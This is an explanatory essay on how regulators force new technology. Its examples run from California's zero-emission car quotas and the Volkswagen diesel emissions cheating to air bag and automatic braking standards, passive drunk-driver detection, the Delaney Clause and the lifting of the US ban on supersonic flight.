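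The technical obstacle seems to have been real. In the 1990s, no carmaker was mass-producing a battery car that could compete with petrol cars on price and range, even though some would have gained by embarrassing their rivals. GM's EV1, which the mandate may have prompted (Legal Planet, *California's Electric Car Culture*, 2024), first ran on lead-acid batteries. The electric cars that later sold well used lithium-ion batteries, which manufacturers had first developed for portable electronics. The problem was irreducible in the 1990s in the sense that it could not be solved at an acceptable cost, but that changed. Plug-in cars passed a tenth of new-car sales in California in about 2021, some 18 years after the original deadline.

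In 2022 the board set new quotas, rising from 35 percent of 2026 models to 100 percent in 2035, which revived the argument about feasibility. The Union of Concerned Scientists, which campaigns for the rules, argued in *What the Auto Industry Isn’t Telling You About California’s Clean Vehicle Rules* that companies could meet the 2026 quota with fewer sales than opponents said.

California needs a waiver from the EPA to set its own car limits. It has received more than 100, and 16 other states follow at least some of its rules, according to *Vehicle emissions fight score update* (Dow, 2026). In 2025, after Toyota, GM and other carmakers had lobbied for relief, Congress withdrew the state's authority for the 2035 rule before anyone could find out whether carmakers could meet it. California sued, and the case was still pending in early November 2026.

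A second dispute concerns four older waivers, which the EPA sent to Congress in June 2026 under a law that lets the Senate repeal regulations by a simple majority. California objected that a waiver is not a regulation, and on September 2 a federal judge, Beryl Howell, blocked the EPA's effort in a preliminary ruling (Shepardson 2026, *US judge bars EPA effort to send California vehicle emissions rules*). The administration appealed. On November 4 senior Republican senators asked the appeals court to overturn the ruling, although by then the Senate had effectively run out of time to vote (Shepardson 2026, *Republicans ask appeals court to overturn California EPA waiver ruling*).

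Carmakers already comply with these older standards, as Reichmuth (2026) points out in *Why the EPA Is Attacking California’s Clean Car Standards (Again)*, so the dispute can't be about whether the technology exists. Reichmuth, who works for the Union of Concerned Scientists, thinks the EPA is targeting the older standards because California could fall back on them if it loses the newer ones. For a company planning its research, the probability of enforcement in 2035 depended on elections and court rulings as much as on batteries. Legislators and regulators have little power to bind their successors, who have plenty of time to change a deadline 13 years away.

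### Volkswagen and the limits of a test

A standard also fails if a firm can pass the test without solving the problem. The National Research Council described the American testing system as it stood in 2006. Before selling a model, manufacturers still needed approval, which by then covered 120,000 miles instead of 50,000. They could get it by ageing a catalyst artificially, fitting it to a prototype and putting the prototype through the official test. Later, manufacturers and regulators tested cars that customers had been driving, and regulators could order a recall at the manufacturer's expense. These later tests were good at finding equipment that wore out too soon, but they mostly repeated a known laboratory procedure, so they could miss a car designed to behave differently in the laboratory.

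Volkswagen sold about half a million diesel cars in the United States, from the 2009 to the 2015 model years, with software that detected emissions tests. In the laboratory, a car drives on rollers at prescribed speeds and nobody turns the steering wheel. When the steering, speed and other signals matched this pattern, the software ran the emission controls at full strength. On the road it turned them down, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted nitrogen oxides. The limit was 0.07 grams per mile, so the worst readings were around 2.8 grams, close to the 3.1 grams that a new car could legally emit in 1975.

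Researchers at West Virginia University discovered the gap by putting portable instruments in three diesel cars and driving them on ordinary roads. In results published in 2014, a Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and a Passat 5 to 20 times. A BMW mostly stayed within the limit, which showed that a diesel car could meet the standard. Volkswagen later admitted that its managers had seen no way to build one that would both meet the limits and attract enough customers. The company blamed technical faults for more than a year and confessed in September 2015, when regulators would not approve its 2016 diesels. In 2017 it agreed to plead guilty and pay $4.3 billion in penalties, on top of a much larger settlement that included buying back cars.

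In the model, a firm can cheat instead of doing research or openly missing the deadline. Suppose the software costs $20 million, the regulator has a 10% chance of detecting it, and the fine is again $1 billion. The expected cost of cheating is then $120 million, less than the $200 million an honest firm pays to install a solution it already has. Stricter enforcement against firms that openly miss the deadline makes cheating more tempting unless the regulator also gets better at catching cheaters.

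### Making the threat believable

Regulators can seek evidence from outside suppliers, who profit if a device works. Converter makers contradicted the carmakers in 1964 and 1972. But suppliers have the opposite bias and may exaggerate how ready a device is. They also often need the regulated firms' cooperation to test it in a finished product. Suppliers may also push for a standard that favours their own invention. Puller mentions the oil company Unocal, which researched cleaner petrol while trying to influence California's standard for it.

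*Staged deadlines* replace one enormous penalty with several smaller ones that a regulator might actually impose. They also reveal problems early, because a company that misses an easy first target is unlikely to meet the last one. California gave up this advantage in 1996, when it removed the two early quotas and kept the distant one. But each stage gives firms another chance to ask for a delay, and regulators still grant delays, as they did in 2026 when they postponed the US requirement for automatic braking.

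A *fee* for each substandard product is easier to enforce than a shutdown. In the model, the firm invests if it faces a $500 million fee that is certain to be charged, but not if it faces a $10 billion fine with a probability of 0.03, because the expected fine is only $300 million. If the fee is below the $200 million cost of compliance, the firm will pay it, and between $200 million and $400 million the firm will install a solution but not search for one. A fee is still subject to political risk. In 2025, for example, Congress cut the fine for missing federal fuel-economy standards to zero. The dangerous product also stays on sale while firms pay the fee.

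*Credits* reward a firm for doing better than the standard and let it sell the surplus to firms that fall short. Firms then no longer share an interest in the industry failing to meet the standard. Tesla made more than $500 million from 2009 onwards by selling credits to other manufacturers, many of them to Fiat Chrysler, according to the news site Capital & Main. But the credits depend on the standard for their value, and a repeal wipes out the reward for having invested. Credits also work better for some harms than others. Smog depends on the total emissions of all the cars in a region, so one very clean car can make up for a dirty one, but a safer valve on one family's gas heater does not protect a neighbour whose heater leaks.

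*On-road testing* makes it harder to design a product that performs well only in the laboratory. The European Union added it for new car models in 2017, using portable instruments like the ones that exposed Volkswagen. Weather, traffic and driving style affect the readings, and the instruments are less precise than a laboratory's, so regulators have to leave a margin for error. The EU at first let cars emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides on the road. A test was also valid only within set ranges of temperature, altitude and driving style, and a car could still be much dirtier outside them.

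## Car safety: designing around driver error and waiting for devices that work

The emission rules assumed that engineers could fix a faulty machine. American car safety rules required new technology to protect people from the consequences of driver error, which the rules' supporters never expected to eliminate. A regulator can therefore treat one part of a problem as permanent and another as solvable.

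### From better drivers to survivable crashes

Until the 1960s, most road safety work in the United States aimed to improve drivers and roads. According to *Safety Sells*, Albaum's 2005 history of air bag regulation, police officers, driving teachers and safety associations believed that drivers caused almost every accident and that manufacturers had already made cars as safe as they could. Albaum, who doesn't claim to be neutral, was an insurance executive and served 18 years on the board of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group that insurers fund and that campaigned for air bags.

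Doctors and engineers who studied injuries took a different view. Hugh DeHaven, who had survived a plane crash in the First World War, concluded in 1942 that the human body can briefly withstand 200 times the force of gravity if the force acts across the body rather than along it. Survival depends heavily on how much room a person has to slow down:

average deceleration = speed² ÷ (2 × stopping distance)

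A passenger's head moving at 30 mph decelerates at an average of about 180 times gravity if it stops within two inches against a dashboard, and about 15 times gravity if it stops over two feet. A 1952 study of Indiana crashes found that ejection from the car was associated with most rural deaths, and that most people who died inside the car had hit a door, the steering assembly or the windscreen.

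William Haddon, a public health doctor, and his colleague James Goddard called a person's impact with the car the "second collision". They argued that protection works much better when it is *passive*, meaning it doesn't depend on people's continued cooperation. Public health agencies had learned this from other causes of illness and death. Another doctor, Horace Campbell, told Congress in 1959 that accidents "cannot ever be entirely prevented", so cars should protect people when they happen. This is the "never zero" sense of irreducible, and Campbell used it as a reason to require more of manufacturers. The reformers also argued on practical grounds, as the writer Arthur Stevens had in 1941, that it would be easier to teach a few car executives to design safer cars than to teach everybody to drive safely.

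Manufacturers had little commercial reason to make cars safer. Ford marketed its 1956 cars on safety, with stronger door latches as standard and seat belts as an option. Buyers ordered far more belts than Ford had planned for, but Chevrolet outsold Ford early in the model year, and many in the industry concluded that "safety does not sell".

Ralph Nader's book *Unsafe at Any Speed* and a series of Senate hearings brought the issue to the public in 1965. The next year Congress passed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act, which created a federal agency to set standards for new cars. Haddon became the first head of the agency, which is now the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Its standards must be practicable, meet a need for safety and be stated in objective terms. Many of the early standards concerned *crashworthiness*, or how well a vehicle protects people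 in a crash.

### The air bag rule and the crash dummy

One of the first standards, in 1967, required manufacturers to install seat belts, but few people wore them. According to the record in *Chrysler Corporation v. Department of Transportation*, a 1972 ruling by the Sixth Circuit appeals court, use was 20 to 30 percent for lap belts and 1 to 5 percent for lap and shoulder belts together. The agency decided to require passive restraints, which protect people without their having to do anything. In the best-known kind, the air bag, a sensor detects the sudden deceleration of a crash and triggers a charge that fills a bag with gas. The bag catches the person and then deflates, all within half a second.

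In July 1969 the agency proposed requiring passive restraints in new cars by January 1972. It then moved the date to January 1973, then to July 1973, and then to August 1973. By early 1972 the rule, known as Standard 208, required full passive protection from August 1975. For the two years before that, manufacturers could instead install seat belts with an *interlock*, which kept the engine from starting until the people in front had buckled up.

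Ford, Chrysler, American Motors, Jeep and an association of importers challenged the standard. They argued first that the agency could only require devices that were ready to install. The judges rejected this, because the agency could then never require an improvement that manufacturers had not already made voluntarily. They held that it could set standards that companies could meet only by spending more on safety research. But it could not demand the impossible or put a manufacturer out of business. If a device still wasn't ready as the deadline approached, the agency should consider postponing or even abandoning the requirement.

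The companies also argued that belts were better than air bags. The judges agreed that belts were extremely effective when people wore them. In a Swedish study of more than 28,000 accidents, nobody wearing a lap and shoulder belt had died in a crash below 60 mph. But the judges let the agency choose passive protection because the record contained a projection that no device or law would raise belt use above 60 percent.

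The agency lost on its specifications for the crash dummy. Manufacturers had to show that the forces on a dummy stayed within set limits in a 30 mph crash, but the specifications allowed its neck to be very stiff or very flexible, which changed the force on the head. They also left too much freedom in how the head and chest were built. Two dummies could both meet the specifications and give different results in the same car, so a company could pass its own test and fail the government's. The agency promised not to penalise companies for differences between dummies, but the judges pointed out that officials would then have to decide what had caused each difference. They sent the standard back, and passive restraints had to wait for a better dummy. NHTSA later told Senator Warren Magnuson that the ruling had made the dummy its principal focus.

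The emission rules could rely on an existing test, since laboratories could already measure grams of carbon monoxide. When a failure is harder to measure, the regulator may need to develop a reliable test before it can force anyone to invent a solution.

### The interlock and the long delay

The interlock option still took effect, and most 1974 cars had interlocks. Ford had promoted the device as an alternative to air bags, and its executives had complained to President Richard Nixon about the passive restraint rule in 1971. Early surveys found belt use about twice as high in cars with interlocks as in cars with only a buzzer and warning light. But many drivers hated the interlock. Seat sensors could register a dog or a bag of groceries as a passenger, and a fault could leave a person stranded. In October 1974 Congress prohibited the agency from requiring interlocks or any warning buzzer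 that lasted longer than eight seconds. It also gave itself the power to veto a future air bag rule.

The interlock got more people to wear seat belts, but it failed politically. It penalized drivers every day for forgetting their belts or choosing not to wear them, while it helped them only in the rare event of a crash. Each false alarm also gave someone a reason to complain to a member of Congress.

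Federal policy on passive restraints then reversed several times. The Department of Transportation (1976) proposed to let carmakers keep choosing between passive protection and belts for another year. In December 1976 William Coleman, the transportation secretary, concluded that passive restraints were feasible and affordable, but he asked manufacturers for a voluntary demonstration instead of requiring the restraints. He feared a public backlash like the one against the interlock. The next secretary, Brock Adams, ordered passive restraints in all new cars, phased in from the 1982 to the 1984 models. In 1981 the Reagan administration delayed that rule and then withdrew it.

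The agency's official reason for withdrawing the standard was that carmakers had found a cheap way to comply that might not protect many people. The standard let them choose which device to use, and the agency had expected air bags in about 60 percent of new cars. Instead, carmakers planned to install automatic belts in about 99 percent. These belts close around a person who gets in, but many were easy to detach, and the agency no longer believed they would greatly increase belt use.

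The insurer State Farm and others sued, and the Supreme Court decided the case, *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm*, in 1983. All nine justices found the withdrawal unlawful. If detachable belts were the problem, the agency could have required air bags, and it had not explained why it rejected that option. The Court remarked that the industry had waged "the regulatory equivalent of war against the airbag". The ruling still allowed an agency to drop a technology-forcing standard, but the agency had to justify doing so with evidence, just as it had to justify adopting the standard.

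In July 1984 Elizabeth Dole, the new transportation secretary, tried to combine a technical requirement with an effort to change people's behaviour. Manufacturers had to put passive restraints in 10 percent of their 1987 cars, 25 percent of 1988 cars, 40 percent of 1989 cars and all cars after that. But Dole would drop the requirement if, by April 1989, states with two-thirds of the population had mandatory seat-belt laws that met federal criteria.

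The industry paid for a lobbying campaign in the state capitals. New York passed the first belt law in 1984, and most other states followed within a few years, but many of their laws didn't meet the federal criteria. California's law would lapse if the federal government used it to cancel the air bag rule. The deadline passed without enough qualifying laws, so the country got both belt laws and passive restraints.

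By then some manufacturers had changed their minds about air bags. Chrysler, whose chairman Lee Iacocca had opposed them for years, made driver air bags standard in its American-built cars and advertised the fact. Albaum points out that the rule never specified air bags. Air bags replaced automatic belts because buyers thought they were safer. In 1991 Congress passed a law requiring driver and front-passenger air bags in all cars from the 1998 model year and all light trucks from the 1999 model year.

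Air bags took more than 25 years to go from the first proposed deadline to a requirement for every new car, far longer than catalytic converters did. One reason was that NHTSA could move its own deadlines, and every new administration had a chance to do so. Another was that most people accepted a catalytic converter under the car more easily than a device that locked the ignition or exploded in front of their faces.

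### The lives air bags saved and the people they killed

NHTSA estimates that frontal air bags saved about 50,000 lives in the United States from 1987 to 2017, about 2,800 of them in 2017. Officials in the 1970s hoped that passive restraints would save up to 12,000 lives a year. They assumed that most people would keep riding without seat belts, and an air bag adds much less protection for someone already wearing a belt. Seat belts saved about 15,000 lives in 2017.

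The 1972 assumption that human nature limited seat belt use to 60 percent was too pessimistic. Use rose from about 14 percent in 1984 to about half by 1990, after the state belt laws, and has been around 90 percent in recent years. It depended on laws, police enforcement and habit. Requiring air bags was still worthwhile, but a regulator who had also pressed for belt laws in 1972 could probably have saved many people during the long dispute.

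The pessimistic assumption also affected the design of the bags. To pass the test, a bag had to stop an unbelted dummy the size of an average man in a 30 mph crash, so it had to inflate fast and hard. That force could kill a child or small adult who was close to the bag when it opened. Federal investigators attributed more than 290 deaths in survivable, low-speed crashes from 1990 to 2008 to frontal air bags. Over 80 percent of those killed were unbelted or wearing their belts wrongly. Most were passengers, and more than 90 percent of those passengers were children and infants.

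Engineers had known for decades that airbags could harm people sitting too close. The Sixth Circuit listed this danger among the problems that companies were working on in 1972, and one supplier, Eaton, expected to solve the problem of a child standing near the dashboard "in the near future". That forecast helped convince the judges that the standard was practicable.

In 1997 the agency changed the test so that manufacturers could use less powerful air bags, and safety groups urged parents to put children in the back seat. A later rule, which manufacturers phased in between 2003 and 2006, required systems that protect children and small adults, not just average men, for example by keeping the bag from inflating when a small child is in the seat. Nearly 90 percent of the deaths caused by air bags occurred in vehicles made before 1998, so the redesign seems to have worked. Air bags saved about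 170 people for each one they killed, but those killed included many children who would otherwise have survived.

### Automatic emergency braking

*Automatic emergency braking* (AEB) is designed to correct a driver's mistake before a crash, whereas air bags reduce the harm once the crash has begun. Cameras, radar or other sensors detect a vehicle or a person ahead, and a computer warns the driver. If the driver doesn't brake, or brakes too gently, the computer applies the brakes.

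In 2016 twenty manufacturers promised to fit automatic emergency braking to at least 95 percent of their new light vehicles. The performance requirement was modest. According to IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026), a system qualified if it slowed the car by 10 mph in a test at either 12 or 25 mph, or by 5 mph in both. The last company to meet the pledge for heavier vehicles did so in 2026. The pledge worked somewhat like a best-available-technology standard, because it spread existing systems without requiring much improvement.

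Congress ordered a binding rule in 2021. The result was Standard 127, which the agency issued in 2024 and explained in NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*. By September 2029 almost every new car and light truck would have to meet these requirements:

- The system must brake for an imminent collision with a vehicle at speeds up to 90 mph, and with a pedestrian at speeds up to 45 mph.
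- On a test track, the car must avoid touching a vehicle ahead from speeds up to 50 mph if the driver does nothing, and up to 62 mph if the driver brakes too weakly.
- It must avoid touching a pedestrian dummy from speeds up to 40 mph, depending on the scenario, in daylight and in the dark.
- It must not brake hard when it drives over a steel plate or between two parked cars.
- It must warn the driver if the system stops working properly, and it can't have a switch whose only purpose is to turn AEB off.

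Higher speeds make the problem much harder, because the distance a car needs to stop grows with the square of its speed. A car that brakes hard on a dry road needs about 7 metres to stop from 25 mph, but about 28 metres from 50 mph. At the higher speed, the computer has to recognise the danger from four times as far away and brake more than a second before the collision, when an attentive driver might still be planning to swerve. If it waits until it is certain, the car hits the obstacle, but acting earlier produces more *false positives*, cases in which a safety device acts when there is no danger. Sudden braking for no reason can cause a rear-end crash.

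In 2023 the agency tested six new vehicles. The table gives results from three of the harder scenarios, in which the driver did not brake.

| Vehicle | Stopped car ahead, from up to 50 mph | Car ahead brakes hard, both at 50 mph | Pedestrian walking along a dark road, low beams, from up to 40 mph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toyota Corolla Hybrid | Avoided in every run | Hit in 3 of 5 runs, at 2–3 mph | Avoided at all speeds |
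| Mazda CX-90 | Avoided up to 37 mph; hit at about 13 mph from 43 mph | Hit at 13 mph | Avoided up to 37 mph |
| Hyundai Ioniq 5 | Avoided up to 31 mph; hit at 1–2 mph from 37 mph | Hit at about 9 mph | Avoided up to 37 mph |
| Ford F-150 Lightning | Avoided up to 31 mph; hit in 3 of 5 runs from 37 mph | Hit at about 8 mph | Avoided up to 25 mph |
| Nissan Pathfinder | Avoided up to 31 mph; hit at 22 mph from 37 mph | Hit at 17 mph | Hit at every speed tested |
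| BMW iX | Hit in 4 of 15 runs from 31 mph or less, at almost full speed | Avoided in every run | Avoided up to 25 mph |

The Corolla, which cost less than the average new car, came closest to passing. It avoided the pedestrian dummy in every scenario, and its only failures in the tests with vehicles were three very gentle collisions. Oddly, the BMW did best in the hardest of the three scenarios but sometimes barely slowed down for a stopped car at city speeds. When testers set its electric motor to slow the car as strongly as possible, it avoided the stopped car in every run up to 50 mph.

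NHTSA estimated that the standard would save at least 362 lives and prevent 24,321 injuries a year, at an annual cost of $354 million. Most vehicles would only need better software, and about 5 percent would need an extra radar sensor.

### Whether the braking standard is possible

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *Automakers Seek Repeal of Biden Department of Transportation’s Flawed Automatic Emergency Braking* (2025) calls the standard "practically impossible with available technology". The Alliance, the carmakers' main lobby group, supports this by noting that only one tested vehicle met the stopping requirements. But if an affordable car nearly passes a test it wasn't designed for, it is hard to believe that existing technology can't meet the standard. A weaker and more plausible objection is that one good model doesn't prove manufacturers can bring every pickup and sports car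 to the same level on schedule.

Suppliers disagreed about whether the requirement was practicable. Luminar and Adasky, which make sensors, told the agency that current technology could avoid all contact in the tests. ZF, Aptiv and Hyundai Mobis, larger suppliers of car parts, thought the requirement was impracticable. Luminar and Adasky would gain from a rule that made carmakers buy better sensors, while the large suppliers depend on carmakers for most of their business, so neither group's opinion is enough to answer the question.

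The carmakers' best objection is to the demand for a perfect result. They asked the agency to accept contact at speeds up to about 6 mph, or to pass a car that succeeded in, say, five runs out of seven. The agency refused both requests, and it set no limit on the number of runs it could make with one car. A car that avoids the target 99 percent of the time would still have about a 40 percent chance of hitting it at least once in 50 independent runs, and a single collision would fail the car. If some failures will always remain, a pass rate is a more sensible requirement than perfection. Allowing low-speed contact would also have excused all three of the Corolla's collisions, with little loss of safety.

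The carmakers preferred a European-style rule, under which a system can pass at higher speeds if it slows the car enough to make serious injury unlikely. This would reduce the pressure to brake early, and so reduce the risk of false positives. But it would also give companies less reason to improve systems that already slow the car but don't stop it.

NHTSA (2024) rejected most of these objections in November 2024. It acknowledged that the standard was technology-forcing and relied on the power to set such standards, which the Sixth Circuit had recognised in 1972. It also had evidence that the technology was improving rapidly. When IIHS tested vehicles approaching a stopped car at 43 mph, 10 percent of 2023 models avoided the target in every run, compared with 56 percent of 2024 models.

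The Alliance sued in January 2025, three days before the presidency changed hands. According to *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026), the new administration asked the court in February 2025 to suspend the case so it could review the rule. In March 2026 the administration told the court it was preparing to give manufacturers two more years to comply.

On November 24, 2026, NHTSA formally proposed moving the automatic emergency braking deadline for large manufacturers from September 2029 to September 2031. In *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, the agency's head, Jonathan Morrison, said the technology "has not progressed as much as expected". In preliminary tests, 2025 models still had trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. The agency also asked the public for evidence on false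 positives and on whether the standard is practicable, so it could weaken the requirements as well as delay them. The 2029 deadline stands until the agency adopts a final rule.

The announcement gave no figures from the tests, so outsiders can't tell whether the cars failed narrowly or badly. The 2025 models are also weak evidence of how cars will perform in 2029. Manufacturers design cars years in advance, and the agency only issued the standard in May 2024, so engineers would have finished much of the work on those models before they knew what the standard required. For most of 2026, carmakers had good reason to expect a delay, which under the hold-up model would have given them less reason to hurry.

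Cathy Chase, the president of Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, an alliance of consumer groups, health groups and insurers, called the change "an unnecessary delay". In *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule*, Chase (2026) argues that the industry should be able to meet the original date because 90 percent of new cars already have some form of AEB. That figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because a system counts even if it only slows a car by 10 mph from 25 mph. Chase also finds it confusing that the same department is speeding up the approval of driverless cars, which rely on automatic braking. Driverless cars are better evidence that the technology exists, though they can carry sensors that would be too expensive for a family car.

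The agency estimates that a two-year delay would result in about 700 additional deaths. The true number would be lower if manufacturers improved their systems early, as many have done in response to IIHS ratings. The government's ratings will put less pressure on them for now, because NHTSA (2025) postponed its new recommendations on driver-assistance technology by one model year after carmakers raised concerns.

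### Detecting impaired drivers

Congress went further with drunk driving in 2021, when it ordered NHTSA to require technology in new passenger vehicles that detects an impaired driver and then prevents or limits driving. The system can monitor how the person drives, measure whether their blood alcohol is at or above the legal limit of 0.08 grams per decilitre, or do both. It has to work passively, so it can't require drivers to blow into a tube.

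NHTSA was supposed to issue the standard by November 15, 2024, and could take up to three more years if the technology wasn't ready. This deadline binds only the regulator. Until NHTSA issues a standard, carmakers face no penalty for failing to develop the device, so the mandate lacks the threat that makes technology forcing work.

The potential benefit is large, since crashes involving a driver over the legal limit killed 12,429 people in 2023, about 30 percent of all road deaths. But *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* (2026), NHTSA's February report to Congress, found no product on the market that detects alcohol impairment both accurately and passively, and gave no date for a standard. Since 2008 NHTSA has worked with a carmakers' research group on two sensors, one for breath that samples the air near the driver and one that shines light into the skin of a finger. Some states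 have put the breath sensor in test vehicles, but neither sensor is ready for public sale. Cameras that watch the driver's face and eyes are already in some cars, mostly to detect drowsiness and inattention.

NHTSA also has a testing problem similar to the one it had with the crash dummy. A standard needs a repeatable test, and the agency can't use a drunk person to test every car. It has built a prototype that imitates a drunk person's breath, and is considering a similar device for the touch sensor. It also has to decide what a car should do if it detects impairment during a trip, because stopping in a traffic lane could cause another crash.

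The agency's view that the technology isn't ready is based partly on statements from industry experts, whose companies would have to install it. But the problem of false positives follows from arithmetic, so it exists whether or not those experts are honest.

Americans make about 227 billion driving trips a year. NHTSA warned that even a system with 99.9 percent accuracy could make "millions to tens of millions" of mistakes annually. That range is too low, because an error rate of 0.1 percent over 227 billion trips gives 227 million mistakes. To keep mistakes in the tens of millions, a system would need to be at least 99.96 percent accurate.

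Nearly all of those mistakes would affect sober people, because nearly all drivers are sober. The report cites an estimate of 127 million episodes of alcohol-impaired driving a year, or about one trip in 1,800. If the system correctly classifies 99.9 percent of impaired drivers and 99.9 percent of sober ones, the results are:

| | Car intervenes | Car does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 127 million impaired trips | 126.9 million | 0.1 million |
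| 226.9 billion sober trips | 226.9 million | 226.6 billion |

Cars would intervene about 354 million times a year, and the driver would be sober in 227 million of those cases (64 percent). With roughly 240 million drivers in the country, that is nearly one wrongful intervention per driver per year.

The calculation is approximate. It combines the number of trips from a 2022 survey with the number of impaired episodes from 2020, when the pandemic changed how people drove. The 127 million figure depends on what people were willing to report, and an "episode" may include more than one trip or a driver below the legal limit. If the true number of impaired trips were three times as high, the share of interventions affecting sober drivers would fall to about 37 percent. The calculation also assumes that every car has the device and that it is equally accurate for everyone. In practice, errors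 would cluster among drivers just below the limit, and a faulty sensor might stop the same person repeatedly.

To keep wrong interventions to one in ten, the system must misjudge no more than about one sober trip in 16,000, an accuracy of 99.994 percent for sober drivers. NHTSA knows of no technology claimed to come close to even 99.9 percent.

Whether 227 million errors are too many depends partly on what the car does when it makes one. Even if the system prevented every death in crashes involving a driver over the limit, which no one should expect, it would wrongly stop about 18,000 sober trips for each life saved. That might be acceptable if each error delayed the driver by ten seconds, but not if the car refused to start and left somebody stranded at night. The interlock's history suggests that drivers would soon complain to Congress about being stranded.

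Following each passive alarm with a proper breath test could reduce the number of sober trips blocked. If the second test were also 99.9 percent accurate and its errors were independent of the first test's, the system would block about 227,000 sober trips instead of 227 million and still catch almost every impaired driver. The errors are unlikely to be fully independent, since mouthwash or a passenger's breath might trigger both tests. It is also unclear whether the law's requirement for passive detection would permit the second test.

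Another way is to test fewer people. Many states require people with drunk-driving convictions to use an ignition interlock, which makes the driver blow into a device before the car will start. NHTSA considers these devices proven. If the driver were over the limit in one in 50 of this group's attempted trips, a test with 99.9 percent accuracy would be wrong in only about 5 percent of the cases where it blocked the car.

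## How use restrictions work and how they end

In some American states, a convicted drunk driver can have the ignition interlock removed only after several months without a failed breath test. That restriction applies to a small group and ends when the driver produces specific evidence. Many use restrictions have no such condition, and some outlast the problem that led to them.

### The parts of a restriction

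A legislature that bans the gas heater from closed rooms must decide what triggers the ban, such as a tenth explosion in one winter. It must also define a closed room, since a room with one open window might or might not count, and it may want to exempt workshops with a gas alarm. Finally, it must decide whether the manufacturer has to prove that a heater with a new valve is safe or the regulator has to prove that it is still dangerous. If the evidence is inconclusive, the side with the burden of proof loses.

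The hardest decision is what evidence to accept. If a valve sticks with probability p on each use, the chance that it works N times in a row is (1 − p)^N, which falls to 5 percent when N is about 3/p. To show with 95 percent confidence that the valve sticks less than once in 100,000 uses, the manufacturer would have to light heaters 300,000 times without a failure. A laboratory could do that for a valve, but the evidence for an aircraft or a car may have to come from years of ordinary use, which a restriction can prevent.

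### A ban with no exit: the Delaney Clause

In 1958 Congress required food manufacturers to prove that a new additive was safe before they used it. For most kinds of harm, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could permit a small amount, commonly a hundredth of the largest dose that had no effect on animals. But under a clause named after Representative James Delaney of New York, the FDA could not approve any additive "found to induce cancer when ingested by man or animal", regardless of the dose or the additive's benefits.

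This was a reasonable rule in 1958, when scientists had no accepted way to work out how much of a carcinogen a person could safely eat. But it had large gaps. It did not cover natural chemicals in food, additives the government had approved before 1958, or ingredients experts generally recognised as safe. It covered pesticide residues only when processing concentrated them above the level allowed on the raw crop, so a residue that was legal on a tomato could be illegal in tomato paste.

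Better detection and more animal testing then made the ban much broader, though people's food was no more dangerous than before. Chemists in the 1950s could typically find a substance in food at a few parts per million. By the 1980s they could find many substances at parts per billion or less, and foods that had seemed free of a carcinogen turned out to contain a trace. Toxicologists were also feeding more chemicals to rodents at very high doses. About half of the chemicals tested caused tumours, according to the biochemists Bruce Ames and Lois Gold.

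In 1977, the FDA proposed to ban saccharin after Canadian researchers found bladder tumours in rats that ate very large amounts. The agency had already banned cyclamate, so saccharin was the only low-calorie sweetener widely available to Americans. Congress blocked the ban within months and required a warning label instead. Researchers later found that saccharin causes these tumours through a process specific to rats, and Congress dropped the label requirement in 2000.

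The FDA tried to create an exemption for trivial risks. In 1986 it approved two cosmetic dyes that caused cancer in animals, because it estimated a user's lifetime cancer risk at one in 19 billion for one dye and one in nine million for the other. If all 240 million Americans had used both, the first would have caused about 0.01 cancers over their lifetimes and the second about 27. In *Public Citizen v. Young* (1987), the D.C. Circuit ruled against the FDA. Congress had written a matching clause for colourings in 1960, and the judges held that it allowed no exception, however small the risk.

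In the same year, a National Research Council committee reported in *Regulating Pesticides in Food* that, under the clause, the EPA could end up refusing a new fungicide with a tiny cancer risk while an older, more dangerous one stayed on the market. The committee estimated that a consistent limit of about one extra cancer per million people would remove 98 percent of the estimated cancer risk from the pesticides it studied. In 1996, Congress took pesticides out of the clause and required a "reasonable certainty" of no harm instead.

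The clause still applies to additives. In 2018 the FDA withdrew its approval of six synthetic flavourings that it considered safe in the amounts people ate. The same chemicals occur naturally in foods such as basil and coffee, which remain legal. In January 2025 the FDA withdrew approval of the dye Red No. 3 because of tumours in male rats, although it said the process that causes them does not occur in humans. Food companies have until January 2027 to stop using it.

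There is a decent case for the clause. An estimated risk of one in 19 billion comes from a model that nobody can check against actual cancer cases, people eat many additives at once, and an absolute rule leaves lobbyists little to negotiate. These arguments are persuasive for dyes, which have almost no benefit for the people who eat them, but much less so for a product people would miss, as Congress discovered with saccharin.

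### A ban that outlived its premise: supersonic flight

An aircraft that flies faster than sound outruns its own pressure waves, which merge into a shock wave that people on the ground hear as a boom. In 1964 the US government produced 1,253 booms over Oklahoma City in about six months to see how residents would react. Thousands complained, and about a quarter of those interviewed said they could not learn to live with the noise.

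The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) banned civil supersonic flight over the United States in 1973. Maharishi (2026), in *U.S. Paves Way for Supersonic Flight Over Land*, attributes the decision to surveys showing concern about noise. But the FAA wrote the ban as a speed limit rather than a noise limit, which hardly mattered at the time because every supersonic aircraft was loud.

Companies could apply to make test flights, including flights to find ways of reducing the boom. Outside the test areas, an applicant had to show that no "measurable" boom pressure would reach the ground. That condition has the same weakness as the Delaney Clause, because more sensitive instruments make it harder to meet even if nobody on the ground can hear the difference.

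Engineers now have two ways to make supersonic flight quieter. One is to shape the aircraft so that its shock waves don't merge into a sharp bang. Researchers demonstrated this in 2003 with a modified fighter jet. NASA's experimental X-59 is meant to produce only a quiet "sonic thump" (Rowe 2026, *Duffy proposes rule for manufacturers to make civil supersonic aircraft*). The other way is to fly high and only slightly faster than sound. Sound travels faster in the warmer air near the ground, so the shock waves bend upward before they reach the ground. The American company Boom Supersonic demonstrated this with a small test aircraft in 2025.

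In June 2025 President Donald Trump ordered the FAA to repeal the ban within 180 days and replace it with a noise standard. The agency published its proposal on June 30, 2026, almost seven months late. According to *FAA拟解禁超音速客机*, a post on the Chinese aerospace blog NASA爱好者 (2026), the proposal would let an aircraft fly supersonic without special permission if its boom raised the pressure on the ground by no more than 0.11 pounds per square foot. Concorde, the supersonic airliner that flew until 2003, raised it by 1.94 pounds per square foot when flying at cruising height, about 18 times as much.

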